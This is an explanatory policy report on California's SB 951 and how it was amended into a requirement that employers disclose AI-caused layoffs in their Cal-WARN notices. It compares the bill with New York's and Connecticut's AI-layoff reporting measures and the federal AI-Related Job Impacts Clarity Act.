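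The analysis lists the changes to the definitions but doesn't explain why AI now had to be the whole cause. Lynch had complained that "primarily" was too broad and impossible to quantify, and under the new wording employers no longer had to estimate AI's share of a decision. But the wording also let an employer avoid the duty by citing any other genuine reason, as Block could have done with its flatter teams. Micheli had already told the labor committee that none of the 160 layoff notices filed in New York in 2025 attributed the cuts solely to AI, which suggested that employers might rarely meet such a standard.

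For many workers, the amended bill no longer required more notice than Cal-WARN. The only people who could still benefit were workers in layoffs of 25 to 49 people, workers at smaller workplaces, public employees and independent contractors, and only if AI or other automation was the sole cause.

The employers' coalition still opposed the bill. In its letter to the Assembly's labor committee, it called the shorter notice period and the stricter causation standard "modest improvements" and complained that the 25-worker trigger was still half of Cal-WARN's.

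## Attempts elsewhere to make employers report AI layoffs

In April 2026, New York was the only state with results from asking employers about AI layoffs. Its labor department had been asking employers about automation for about a year, and Chris Micheli told California senators that month that no New York employer had attributed a layoff solely to AI. Connecticut began asking in October 2026, and two bills in Congress would require companies nationwide to report AI layoffs.

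### New York's checkbox

In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed that New York ask employers whether their layoffs were tied to AI. Maurer (2025) warned that month in *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act* that AI layoffs would be hard to identify. The state labor department added the question to its layoff-notice form in March with little publicity. In June, Bloomberg's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) said the state had "quietly" become the first to ask.

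An employer ticks a box if "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for the job cuts. The employer then selects the specific technology, such as AI or robots, from a second menu, according to *New York Is First State to Track AI-Related Layoffs*. National Law Review says the box is for layoffs to which technology "contributed". Both descriptions suggest that AI doesn't have to be the only cause, but New York has not specified how large a part it must play.

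It is also unclear whether employers have to answer the checkbox question. They must file the notice itself 90 days before most closings and before layoffs of 250 or more full-time employees, or of 25 or more if they make up a third of the site's staff. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) calls the checkbox "mandatory", but Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs the company Guardian HR, told Giella that employers still lack clear guidance on this.

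A checkbox makes this uncertainty worse because the state can't tell why a box was left blank. Automation may have played no part, the employer may have preferred not to say, or the person filling in the form may have skipped the question.

### No ticks in 160 notices

After a little more than a year, over 160 companies had filed notices, and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to National Law Review. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, wrote in a letter opposing SB 951 that none of more than 160 notices attributed the cuts "solely" to AI, as Micheli had told senators in April. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter in its analysis for the July 1, 2026 hearing. The word "solely" understates the result, because it suggests that some employers may have cited AI alongside other reasons, when none did.

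In December 2026 Giella reported that employers had still filed no notice citing AI. But the article gave no new count and referred to "the year since" the change, so it may rely on the same 160 or so notices. If so, it omits most notices filed in 2026, when employers nationally were citing AI far more often.

Even so, zero is surprisingly low. If 2 percent of employers had been willing to tick the box, about three of the 160 should have done so, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 4 percent. In public, US employers attributed about 6 percent of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI or other technology. Because that is a share of jobs rather than employers, and a few large companies account for much of it, the gap between public statements and the New York notices may be smaller than it looks. But New York's box also covers robots, self-checkout machines and ordinary software,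 and it is hard to believe that none of these contributed to any of the 160 large layoffs and closings.

### When a layoff has several causes

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group said AI is almost never the only cause of a layoff, because companies also respond to the economy, their budgets and their markets, and these reasons are hard to separate from their use of new technology. The committee's staff agreed that no layoff was likely to be due to AI alone.

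A made-up example shows how hard it can be to separate the causes. Suppose a company has 200 support agents who each handle 200 requests a month, or 40,000 in total. Three things then happen in the same year:

- sales fall, and the number of requests drops by a fifth;
- the company installs a chatbot that resolves a quarter of the remaining requests;
- it merges its two support offices, which lets each agent handle 250 requests a month.

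People now have to handle only 24,000 requests. That takes 96 agents, so the company lays off 104.

| Cause | Layoffs if this had been the only change | Layoffs avoided if only this had not happened |
|---|---|---|
| Falling demand | 40 | 24 |
| Chatbot | 50 | 32 |
| Merged offices | 40 | 24 |

The first column adds up to 130, which is more than the 104 layoffs, and the second adds up to 80, which is fewer. The three changes affect one another. For example, a chatbot replaces fewer agents when there are fewer requests to answer. So there is no single correct way to divide the layoffs among the causes.

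The finance director could honestly blame the layoffs on falling sales, the head of operations on the merger, and the head of technology on the chatbot. Fewer people would have lost their jobs if any one of these causes had been absent.

The company's answer would therefore depend on how a question about AI was worded. AI was not the whole cause, so the company would have had nothing to report under the version of SB 951 that the Senate passed. If the standard were "primarily", as in the March version, its lawyers could argue either way, because the chatbot was the largest cause but accounted for only 31 to 48 percent of the layoffs. If the question were whether AI contributed, the answer would clearly be yes.

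This is a good argument against requiring AI to be the only cause, but it doesn't explain New York's result. Employers there could apparently tick the box if technology was one reason among several, and none did. Some may have read the question too strictly, but the result suggests that a looser standard, such as the "substantial part" that California later adopted, won't by itself get employers to report AI layoffs.

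A better argument is that AI may affect hiring more than layoffs. *The Great Turnover* (2026) cites a survey by Resume.org, a résumé-building company, in which 9 percent of hiring managers said AI had fully replaced some roles at their companies, while 45 percent said it had partly reduced the need for new hires. That could make AI layoffs rare, but it wouldn't explain why no employer reported layoffs from any other kind of automation either.

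### Vague wording, bad publicity and no checks

The question is vague, since "technological innovation" could mean almost any new software. The vagueness probably matters less because it confuses employers than because it gives those who don't want to tick the box a reason not to. If employers were just confused, some should have ticked the box by mistake for a routine software upgrade.

One reason employers might not want to tick the box is publicity. Sarah Rodehorst, chief executive of the HR software company Onwards HR, told Bloomberg that there was "real reputational risk" in blaming AI for a layoff, according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). The risk has probably grown because no company has ticked the box, and the first to do so would likely make national news.

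Publicity can't be the whole explanation, though, because some companies do credit AI in public. Jack Dorsey said on X that AI tools had helped Block cut 40 percent of its staff. But Dorsey could choose what to say, while a company that ticks a box on a government form can't explain that it is also growing or retraining some of its workers.

The remaining explanation is that nobody checks the answers. An employer seems to risk little by leaving the box blank, while ticking it leads to a second question and perhaps a call from a reporter. Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until there is clear guidance.

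The lack of checks, combined with fear of publicity, seems the most likely reason that no company reported AI layoffs. The state could test this by comparing the notices with what the same companies told investors and the press. If some companies left the box blank but publicly credited AI for New York layoffs, the problem would be with the reporting. If none did, AI layoffs large enough to require notice might have been rare in New York.

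### Why some employers overstate AI's role

Employers can also have a reason to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. In Resume.org's survey, 59 percent of hiring managers said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than citing financial constraints. An employer that cites AI can present a layoff as progress instead of citing a lack of money, which may worry its investors and customers.

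The survey is weak evidence of how often this happens. Resume.org questioned 1,000 US hiring managers in December 2025, according to its press release for *The Great Turnover*. Surveys like this bring publicity to the companies that run them and often don't use random samples. Resume Genius, a competitor, discloses that people opt in to its online surveys. If Resume.org recruited respondents the same way, they may not be typical hiring managers. Many hiring managers also have no say in how their company announces a layoff.

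The 59 percent figure also covers hiring freezes as well as layoffs, and it combines what managers emphasized with why they emphasized it. *Survey Finds 6 in 10 Companies Make AI the Scapegoat for Layoffs*, from the New Jersey business association NJBIA, has a title that goes further than the survey, because the respondents were individual managers and a manager can emphasize AI without blaming it falsely.

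Of the managers surveyed, 59 percent emphasized AI, and 45 percent said it had had little or no effect on staffing. These figures add up to 104 percent, so if all the respondents answered both questions, at least 4 percent gave both answers. The overlap could be much larger, but the published results don't include it. Most of the managers who emphasized AI may have worked at companies where it had reduced the need for staff.

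The survey still allows a rough comparison with New York. Among companies that expected layoffs in 2026, 44 percent named AI as a top driver, and 17 percent gave AI or automation as the primary reason. If 17 percent of New York's 160 notices had cited AI or automation, there would have been about 27 such notices, but there were none. The survey covered planned layoffs of any size nationwide, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

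A company may exaggerate AI's role in layoffs in public and still not report it on official forms. It may want investors to think that AI is making it more efficient, but not want laid-off workers, unions and officials to hear that workers were replaced by software. Challenger's count relies heavily on public statements, so it is more likely to include layoffs that AI did not cause, while a count of ticked boxes on official forms is more likely to miss layoffs that AI did cause.

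### New York's AI Labor Information Act

New York's legislature later passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act, sponsored by Senator Michelle Hinchey and Assemblymember Harry Bronson. The votes in early June 2026 were 38 to 22 in the Senate and 105 to 35 in the Assembly, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026).

The act would require annual reports from publicly traded companies and from businesses with more than 50 employees that operate in New York. According to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), each employer would report:

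- how many employees AI had displaced, and how many working hours it had eliminated;
- how many jobs and hours it had added;
- how many vacancies the employer had left unfilled because of AI;
- why the employer used AI, how people oversaw it, how it used sensitive personal data, and how the employer managed the risks.

The labor department would then publish yearly totals by industry, region and size of business.

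This would fix some of the checkbox's problems. Employers would have to give numbers, even if they had no large layoff, and would face a fine of $500 a day for not filing. Including unfilled vacancies would also capture some of the lost hiring that layoff notices miss. But an employer could avoid the fine by reporting zeros, unless the state could check the figures.

Senator George Borrello, a Republican who voted against the act, called it "very onerous" and asked how anyone would know that AI was the cause. Borrello wasn't sure whether a business owner who uses ChatGPT to make an advertisement instead of hiring someone would count. The question is fair, because the owner may never have had a position to eliminate or leave unfilled. Borrello suggested that the labor department survey employers instead. Employers might answer a confidential survey more honestly than a public form because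 they would have less fear of publicity, but the survey would be less useful to a workforce board that needs to know which company is about to lay people off.

Hochul had not signed the act by early September, when lawmakers were still pressing for a decision, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

### Connecticut's Public Act 26-15

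Connecticut wrote its question into law. Governor Ned Lamont signed Public Act 26-15, a long bill on AI, on May 27, 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026). One sentence in section 26 requires employers to report AI layoffs, and it has applied since October 1.

Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) requires an employer that files a federal WARN notice with the state labor department to also disclose whether the job cuts are "related to" its own use of AI or to "another technological change". The act defines AI much as California law does but doesn't define "another technological change".

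The phrase "related to" is broader than any of the standards in SB 951. The company with the chatbot would have to answer yes. A company that cuts jobs to help pay for its own AI tools might have to as well, even if the tools do none of the laid-off workers' work. This breadth makes it harder for an employer to justify answering no, but it also makes a yes less informative. Employers don't have to report how many jobs AI affected or which technology they used, so a yes could mean that AI replaced 500 people or that it played a small part in one person's layoff.

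Connecticut's wording has one clear advantage over New York's checkbox: an employer must disclose "whether" the layoffs are related to technology, so it has to answer either way. To hide AI's role, an employer would have to make a false statement to the state, which is a bigger step than leaving a box blank. But section 26 sets no penalty for a false answer and doesn't require the department to check or publish the answers.

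The duty also depends on the federal act and so has the same gaps. For example, an employer whose layoff stays below the federal one-third threshold may have nothing to disclose in Connecticut. Because the duty applies to an employer that "serves" a notice, an employer that unlawfully files none does not seem to violate this part of the law.

Connecticut's act adds a question about AI to the WARN notices that federal law already requires. It requires no new notices, although Giella describes employers as having to issue WARN notices so that the state can evaluate the role of AI. Employers send the answer to the labor department, and the act doesn't require them to give it to the workers.

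Connecticut's labor commissioner decides the form of the disclosure, so the state could still avoid some of New York's problems. The commissioner could explain what "related to" means, with examples, or perhaps ask employers which tasks the technology will take over. A question about tasks would be easier to answer honestly than one about causes. The company with the chatbot, for example, can't say exactly how many layoffs the chatbot caused, but it knows the chatbot resolves a quarter of the requests it receives.

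Connecticut's legislators seem to have expected that one question wouldn't be enough. The same act requires a University of Connecticut institute to study how the state could track AI layoffs, what data its agencies already collect, and what else they should collect. The study must also cover AI's effects on entry-level jobs, because the disclosure won't capture most of these effects when employers stop hiring. It is due on January 1, 2027, three months after employers had to start answering the question.

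The act also creates an online Connecticut AI Academy. From January 2027, the labor department must tell everyone who claims unemployment benefits about the academy's courses, whatever their employer says about AI.

### The federal bills

The federal proposal doesn't rely on layoff notices at all. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced it on November 5, 2025. Under U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), publicly traded companies and federal agencies would report to the Secretary of Labor within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They would have to give:

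- the number of people they laid off;
- the number of people they hired;
- the number of positions that someone had held in the previous quarter and that they had decided not to fill;
- the number of people they were retraining.

In each case, employers would count a person or position only if the reason was "substantially due" to AI. Layoffs and unfilled positions would count only if AI had replaced or automated the work. Employers would also have to give their industry codes, and the secretary could ask for more information.

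Private companies would be covered later. The secretary would have 180 days to write rules on which ones to include, based on factors such as number of employees, revenue and industry. Their reporting duties would have to be in proportion to their size.

Because there is no minimum number of layoffs, the reports would include cuts too small to require a WARN notice. They would also include hiring, so the government could compare the number of jobs that employers said AI had created and eliminated. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish the results and the underlying data within 60 days of the end of each quarter, and would analyze the net effect twice a year. But the reports would come after the layoffs, so they wouldn't give workers or local agencies time to prepare.

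The bill would not remove employers' reasons to stay silent. It sets no penalty for failing to report or for reporting falsely. It requires confidentiality procedures for data from private companies but not from public ones, whose figures the bureau might publish by name. The secretary could, however, collect the information through an existing Labor Department or Census Bureau survey, which could help because employers might be more candid in a statistical survey than in a public report. This would be close to what Borrello suggested in New York.

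It also wouldn't settle how to count layoffs with several causes. The company with the chatbot might report all 104 layoffs, because AI played a substantial part in the whole decision. It might report 50 or 32, depending on how it estimated the chatbot's effect, or none, because the chatbot accounted for less than half. If thousands of companies chose differently, the national total would depend heavily on their methods. Clear instructions with worked examples could prevent much of this inconsistency.

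SB 951 seems to have borrowed from this bill. Both count layoffs "substantially due" to replacement or automation by AI, as well as positions "occupied at any point during the prior quarter" that the employer has decided not to fill. The borrowing may explain why the notice in SB 951 still counted layoffs "substantially due" to AI after the test for giving notice had become stricter.

The sponsors disagree somewhat about what is already known. Hawley said in a statement from the Office of Sen. Warner (2025) that AI "is already replacing American workers". Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat co-leading the House version, said that "we don't yet know when, how, or to what extent" AI will change the workforce, according to the Office of Rep. Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*. Jacobs makes the stronger case for the bill,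 since collecting data is most useful when the answer is uncertain.

Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, introduced the House version of the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* in June 2026 with Jacobs and James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate. Its reporting duties are the same as those in the Senate bill.

| Measure | Who reports | AI's role | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York checkbox | Employers filing state layoff notices | A reason for the layoffs | With the notice | In use since March 2025 |
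| New York AI Labor Information Act | Public companies and businesses with more than 50 employees | Jobs or hours lost or added because of AI | Every year | Passed in June 2026, unsigned in early September |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Employers filing federal WARN notices | Layoffs "related to" AI or other technological change | With the notice | In force since October 1, 2026 |
| Federal bills | Public companies, federal agencies and some private companies | "Substantially due" to AI | Every quarter | Introduced in both houses |

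The Senate sent its bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Hawley introduced it. In December 2026, Giella still listed both versions among the bills before Congress. If neither passes both houses before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, both will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

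## The Assembly, June to August 2026: folded into existing law

On May 21, 2026, the day after the Senate passed SB 951, Governor Newsom ordered a review of Cal-WARN, which the bill overlapped. Executive Order N-6-26 gave the state's labor agency 180 days to recommend changes, and employers soon cited the review as a reason to delay the bill. The Assembly still went ahead, and by the end of August it had moved the bill's layoff notice into Cal-WARN and removed the separate notice about hiring.

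### What the executive order required

Two days earlier, Newsom had talked about much bigger changes. He told an audience in Washington that "the whole system has to be reimagined" and raised ideas such as wage replacement for people who lose their jobs to AI. The order mostly asked agencies for studies and plans. These covered severance pay, job training, employee ownership of companies and several other subjects, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026). Staff of the Assembly's privacy committee, whose analysis CalMatters reproduces, observed that the order commissioned studies but did not empower workers to contend with AI at work.

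Three of the order's requirements overlapped with SB 951:

- The Labor and Workforce Development Agency, which oversees EDD, had until November 17 to recommend changes that would make Cal-WARN a source of "early warning data" on industry trends.
- EDD had 90 days to launch a dashboard on AI's employment effects, using unemployment insurance records.
- EDD had to summarize what businesses said about technology's role in their hiring and workforce decisions, twice a year through the end of 2027, according to K&L Gates' *California Lays the Groundwork for More Sweeping AI Workforce Regulation* (2026).

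The last item requires EDD to report. Another law firm's summary, Reed Smith's *What's new in California's response to AI workforce disruption*, describes it as "biannual employer reporting", which could sound like a duty on employers. Neither the governor's office nor K&L Gates mentions any requirement for businesses to answer.

EDD and the California Policy Lab launched the dashboard first, on June 25, about eight weeks before the deadline. It is the unemployment tracker that showed no statewide surge in claims from workers in AI-exposed occupations, and the lab updates it monthly.

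The labor agency does not appear to have published any Cal-WARN recommendations by early December 2026, more than two weeks after they were due. The order required the agency only to give them to the governor, so they may exist without being public.

### The case for waiting

The employers' coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the order had set up "a deliberate, evidence-based process" for updating Cal-WARN. It wrote that SB 951 would preempt that process by imposing new mandates before the review was complete.

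The coalition was right about the timing, since Newsom signed the bill on September 30, seven weeks before the recommendations were due. But "preempt" is too strong, because the agency could still recommend anything, including changes to SB 951. Its recommendations would also change nothing until the Legislature passed another bill, probably in 2027, so by waiting the state would have lost about a year of data.

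Going first meant that employers might have to change their notices twice. That burden would have been much greater under the bill the coalition was writing about, a separate law with its own definitions and recipients, than under the Legislature's final version, which required only a few extra lines in a Cal-WARN notice.

In August the coalition made a second argument based on the order, calling the bill's notices "duplicative" because the new tracker already recorded the occupation, industry and region of everyone who claimed unemployment benefits. It dated the tracker's launch to July 23, a month after the actual launch, perhaps because the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency posted its own announcement, *Introducing The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026), on July 24.

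This argument was weaker than the first. The tracker sorts claims by how exposed a person's occupation is to AI, not by why the person lost the job. A software developer whose employer ran out of money counts the same as one whose employer replaced developers with AI. California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026) reported that people with master's degrees and doctorates in highly exposed occupations had filed 16,000 to 22,000 claims a month since mid-2023, up from about 13,000 in November 2022. It also cautioned that the tracker cannot determine whether AI directly caused specific layoffs.

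People also file claims after they lose their jobs, while a Cal-WARN notice is due 60 days before. The tracker therefore can't warn a workforce board that a particular office is about to close.

### June 22: a trigger of 50 workers

The Assembly's labor committee voted 5 to 0 on June 10 to approve the Senate's version. The committee's staff analysis, reproduced by CalMatters, shows that the coalition still objected to the 25-worker trigger, the coverage of independent contractors and the required details about AI systems.

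Reyes's amendments of June 22 answered some of these objections. They raised the trigger to 50 workers within 30 days and limited the bill to public bodies and to companies with a facility of 75 or more people, as in Cal-WARN. Employers no longer had to justify their use of AI, but they still had to name the vendor. The bill still included independent contractors and applied only to layoffs caused entirely by AI. The legislative analyses give no reason for the changes, but the changes closely match the coalition's requests, which very likely prompted them.

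Under the amendments, community college districts that already sent layoff notices under the Education Code would report AI displacements to EDD once a year instead of following the new notice rules. School districts had won the same arrangement in May.

One change may have been a drafting mistake. Reyes replaced the bill's own back-pay formula with a reference to sections 1403 to 1407 of the Labor Code, which cover Cal-WARN's fines, lawsuits and enforcement. The reference omits section 1402, which covers back pay. As a result, contractors and public employees, who had no claim under Cal-WARN itself, would apparently have lost any right to back pay if their employer gave no notice.

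### July 2: one notice law instead of two

By late June, SB 951 had the same notice period, trigger and minimum facility size as Cal-WARN. Its layoff notice now differed mainly in covering contractors and public employees, including questions about AI, and adding protections for displaced workers. The privacy committee's staff thought two laws so similar would confuse employers, and gave a community college district as an example.

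Suppose the district replaced both full-time employees and independent contractors with AI. It would have to send the contractors a notice that complied with SB 951, and the employees a notice that complied with both SB 951 and Cal-WARN. SB 951 would also require it to inform every city council member and county supervisor about both groups, and Cal-WARN would require it to inform the chief elected officials about the employees.

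The staff's point was sound, but a college was a poor example. Cal-WARN covers only industrial and commercial facilities, and AB 2530, a 2026 bill to add public agencies, had already stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Many college districts would also have qualified for the annual report instead.

A private company could also have faced the same problem. For example, if an insurer had used AI to replace 45 claims clerks and 10 freelance adjusters at one office, SB 951 would have applied because 55 workers were losing their work. Cal-WARN would not have applied, because only 45 of them were employees. If the insurer had laid off five more clerks, both laws would have covered the clerks, but only SB 951 would have covered the adjusters.

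At the July 1 hearing, Reyes agreed to move the layoff notice into Cal-WARN, and the committee passed the bill 11 to 2. The amended text appeared the next day. An employer that already owed a Cal-WARN notice would add information about AI to it, and Cal-WARN's rules would determine who received the notice and what happened if the employer didn't send it. This restored back pay as the remedy for workers who got no notice, but the bill no longer entitled contractors and public employees to notice.

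The same amendments removed the right of first bid and the ban on discharging workers during the notice period. Cal-WARN has neither provision, and the committee's staff had noted that both would treat workers who lost their jobs to AI differently from other laid-off workers.

The Assembly's changes removed protections for displaced workers from the bill, but they may improve the state's data. A company that cited AI would no longer take on extra duties to those workers, and would only have to fill in a few more lines of a notice it was already sending. Companies might still leave AI out to avoid bad publicity, but the bill no longer gave them much additional reason to do so.

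### From "in whole" to "in substantial part"

The July amendments also changed how large a role AI had to play in a layoff. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group had written that a layoff being "caused in whole" by AI was "a fact that is nearly impossible to establish", and the committee's staff largely agreed.

The group had offered this criticism of the "in whole" wording as an argument against the bill, but the committee treated it as a reason to broaden the standard. Reyes accepted "in whole or in substantial part", the wording she had started with in February and had narrowed to "primarily" in March and to "in whole" in May.

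This was probably the Assembly's most important change to the layoff notice. The company in the earlier example, whose chatbot was one of three causes of its 104 layoffs, would have had nothing to report under the Senate's text but probably would have had something to report under the July text.

### A broader hiring notice, and what it would cost

While the layoff notice became simpler, the hiring disruption notice, which employers would file when AI led them to stop hiring for a position, became more demanding. The July text extended it in several ways:

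- AI had to be only a substantial part of the cause.
- It covered employers of any size again, after June's limit of 75 people, and all school and college districts.
- It applied when an employer stopped contracting for a position as well as when it stopped hiring.
- An employer had to file even if people in that position kept their jobs. A law firm that stopped recruiting paralegals because of AI, but kept the 12 it had, would have owed a notice.

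The July text was also the first version to set a penalty. An employer that failed to file could owe up to $500 a day, and the Labor Commissioner could investigate and issue citations.

The commissioner's office estimated that enforcement would cost about $1.5 million in the first year and $1.4 million a year after that, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis for August 5, which CalMatters reproduces. Most of the work would come from the hiring notice. The office expected to hire AI experts for what would probably be long investigations into whether an employer had stopped hiring because of AI and failed to report it.

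A decision to stop hiring is harder to investigate than a layoff. A layoff has a date and a list of named people who can complain, but the people a company would have hired usually don't know who they are. An investigator would have to establish that the company had stopped hiring, that it meant to stop for good, and that AI was a substantial part of the reason.

EDD's own estimate, by contrast, fell from $1.8 million in May to about $10,000 for setup, and from at least $400,000 to $100,000 for yearly costs, probably because EDD could now handle the notices through its existing Cal-WARN process.

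Public employers differed on how much compliance would cost. The community colleges expected minor costs for filing a notice if they ever stopped hiring for a position because of AI. The University of California expected significant costs because it planned to set up a university-wide system for reviewing AI-related workforce decisions, with legal review and training. It also warned that the duty might delay its adoption of new technology. The university opposed the bill at the time, which gave it some reason to estimate high, but an employer with that many departments might well need a central system to know when one of them had stopped hiring.

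### August 13 and 21: the hiring notice goes

The Appropriations Committee passed the bill 10 to 3 on August 13, with amendments that narrowed the hiring notice. Private employers would have to give this notice only if they had an establishment with 75 or more people. A company that ended an outside contract in order to give the work to its own employees would not have to report it.

In June the labor committee's staff had recommended a different limit, a minimum number of positions. Under the August 13 text, an employer with 80 people would still have had to file when it stopped hiring for a single job. The same amendments also added "any business" that used contractors to the list of employers. Read literally, this could have covered a ten-person shop that paid an outside bookkeeping firm, despite the new size limit.

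None of this mattered for long. On August 21 the Assembly removed the hiring notice altogether, along with its penalty. EDD must instead send the Legislature a report on how AI affects hiring by January 1, 2028. The report has to include "one or more" of four things:

- recommendations for a future hiring notice;
- trends in hiring for occupations with different levels of exposure to AI;
- a summary of how businesses use AI and how it affects their hiring;
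- a summary of existing research.

A literature review would therefore be enough for EDD to comply. EDD could also do much more, including using the first item to propose the notice that the Assembly had just removed.

The Senate's final analysis explains that the layoff notice moved into Cal-WARN to avoid redundancy and confusion, but it gives no reason for dropping the hiring notice. Cost is the most likely reason, since the hiring notice accounted for most of the $1.4 million a year. Opposition from public employers probably mattered too, because the hiring notice was the last remaining part of the bill that applied to them. By August 26 the Senate's list of opponents no longer included the University of California, the League of California Cities or the state association of counties. All three had opposed the bill in July unless the Legislature amended it.

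The floor analyses of August 21 and August 31 repeated the $1.5 million and $1.4 million estimates, although the bill no longer included the notice that accounted for most of that cost. Neither estimate applies to the law Newsom signed.

### When the vendor's name was dropped

Every version of the bill from February to August 13 required employers to identify whoever had developed, sold or leased the AI system. The August 21 text removes that requirement and keeps only the requirement to state the "category or type" of system. The Assembly's floor analysis of that text still incorrectly lists the vendor's name among the required contents.

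Dropping the name removed most of the risk that employers would breach confidentiality agreements with their vendors. But it also means EDD won't learn from the notices which companies' products are replacing which jobs.

| Provision | Text from the Senate | June 22 | July 2 | August 13 | August 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff trigger | 25 workers in 30 days | 50 workers in 30 days | Cal-WARN's own triggers | Same | Same |
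| AI's part in the layoff | In whole | In whole | In whole or in substantial part | Same | Same |
| First bid and discharge ban | Included | Included | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Layoff notice for contractors | Required | Required | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Private employers owing a hiring notice | Any size | 75 or more people | Any size | 75 or more people | None |
| Fine for not filing a hiring notice | None | None | Up to $500 a day | Up to $500 a day | None |
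| AI vendor's name | Required | Required | Required | Required | Removed |

### Hiring freezes without a filing

Suppose two companies each use AI to do the work of 60 support agents. The first lays off all 60 in a month and has to report that AI was a substantial part of the cause. The second stops hiring agents, and 60 of them leave over two years. It ends up with the same number of jobs as the first but doesn't have to report anything.

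The second company may be more typical, given the payroll evidence that young workers fared worse mainly because employers hired less. The state's tracker doesn't measure reduced hiring, because it counts only people who claim unemployment benefits. Until the 2028 report, the closest substitute is EDD's summary of business feedback under the executive order, which seems to depend on what businesses choose to report.

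The hiring notice would have filled only part of the gap. It didn't cover employers that hired fewer people without stopping altogether. Only a permanent change required a notice, so a company that had stopped hiring could have avoided giving one by saying that it might start again. The form nevertheless asked whether the change was permanent or temporary. Given how few employers had reported AI layoffs in New York, California might have received very few hiring notices, and the commissioner would have had trouble proving that others were missing.

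Still, even a modest number of notices would have identified occupations that employers had stopped recruiting for, which EDD can't learn from claims data. The state could have saved money by keeping the notice and dropping the fine, as in the Senate's version. Compliance would have been nearly voluntary, but the state would have avoided most of the investigations that made the notice expensive.

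### The final votes

The Assembly passed SB 951 on August 31 by 56 votes to 15. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the same day, 29 to 10. The Senate vote was similar to the 28 to 9 vote in May, though the bill now did much less.

The business coalition opposed the bill to the end, still citing the $823.7 million in settlements. The California Federation of Labor Unions continued to support it. In August the federation called the bill "a small, but crucial first step", the same words it had used in April, when the text required 90 days' notice and gave displaced workers first bid on other jobs. The bill reached Newsom on September 9.

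## The law as signed in September 2026

Newsom signed SB 951 on September 30, 2026, and it became Chapter 860 of the Statutes of 2026. The law applies only to employers that already owe a layoff notice under Cal-WARN. It requires them to add a few lines to that notice if AI or other automation was a substantial cause of the layoff.

### What employers have to add

An employer has to answer two questions in order. Does Cal-WARN require a notice at all, because of 50 layoffs within 30 days, a closing, or a move of 100 miles or more? If so, did AI or other automated technology cause that event "in whole or in substantial part", by replacing or automating people's positions? If the answer to both is yes, the notice must include four more items, according to the text that CalMatters reproduces:

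- the number of layoffs "substantially due" to the technology, with the occupations and work locations;
- the job functions of those workers that the technology will take over;
- the "specific category or type" of AI system or other technology;
- the statement "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top.

The statement at the top was added late, in the August 21 text. It will help EDD pick out the notices that involve AI. It also makes the cause the first thing workers and reporters see, which may discourage employers who already worry about publicity.

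The August 21 text also fixed an old mismatch in the bill by extending the first two items, which had covered only AI, to "other automated technology."

The law keeps the February bill's definition of AI, which depends on whether a system infers from its input how to generate outputs. A customer service chatbot and a warehouse robot controlled by an AI model both fit this definition. A payroll program that only applies fixed rules probably doesn't. The distinction will seldom matter, because an employer must give the same information about "other automated technology". The more important limit is that the technology must replace or automate positions, so software that only helps existing staff doesn't count, and neither do job cuts made to pay for data centers.

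The signed law does not define "technological displacement", the bill's main term since February. Reyes removed the definition in July along with the separate act, but the third item in the notice still uses the term. The omission is probably harmless, because the law fully describes the required cause just before the list of notice items.

The lack of a definition for "substantial" is a bigger problem, because employers have to apply the word first to the whole event and then to individual layoffs. Suppose a company lays off 60 people and AI is the only reason for five of those layoffs. AI probably didn't cause the mass layoff "in substantial part", so the company would have nothing to report, even about those five. The company in the earlier example, whose chatbot was one of three causes of 104 layoffs, clearly has to report something, but the number is as open to argument as it would be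 under the federal bill.

An employer that decides AI wasn't a substantial cause leaves the items out, so its notice looks the same as one from an employer that never considered the question. Connecticut avoids this by requiring employers to disclose "whether" their layoffs are related to technology.

### What EDD has to publish

EDD must publish a summary of the AI notices on its website as part of its regular Cal-WARN reporting, and post a statewide summary every quarter. The law doesn't specify what the summaries should contain, so EDD could break the figures down by occupation and county or publish little more than a total.

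The February bill would have given the public a database of individual notices. The Employment Development Department's guide for employers, *Layoff Services WARN*, directs people to a public-records portal with a category for WARN notices, so researchers may still be able to get individual notices there.

EDD must report to the Legislature on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028. For this report, the law defines a "technological cessation in hiring" as a permanent end to hiring or contracting for a position, caused "in whole or in part" by AI or other automation. The report could cover more cases than the hiring notice that the Assembly removed in August, which would have applied only if AI was a substantial part of the cause. The law requires only one report, and the section requiring it expires on January 1, 2029. The duties to give and summarize layoff notices have no end date. The law appropriates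 no money for any of this work.

### When the law takes effect

SB 951 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Newsweek gave the date as July 2027, but that is when the duties begin under SB 947, the companion bill on automated firing decisions.

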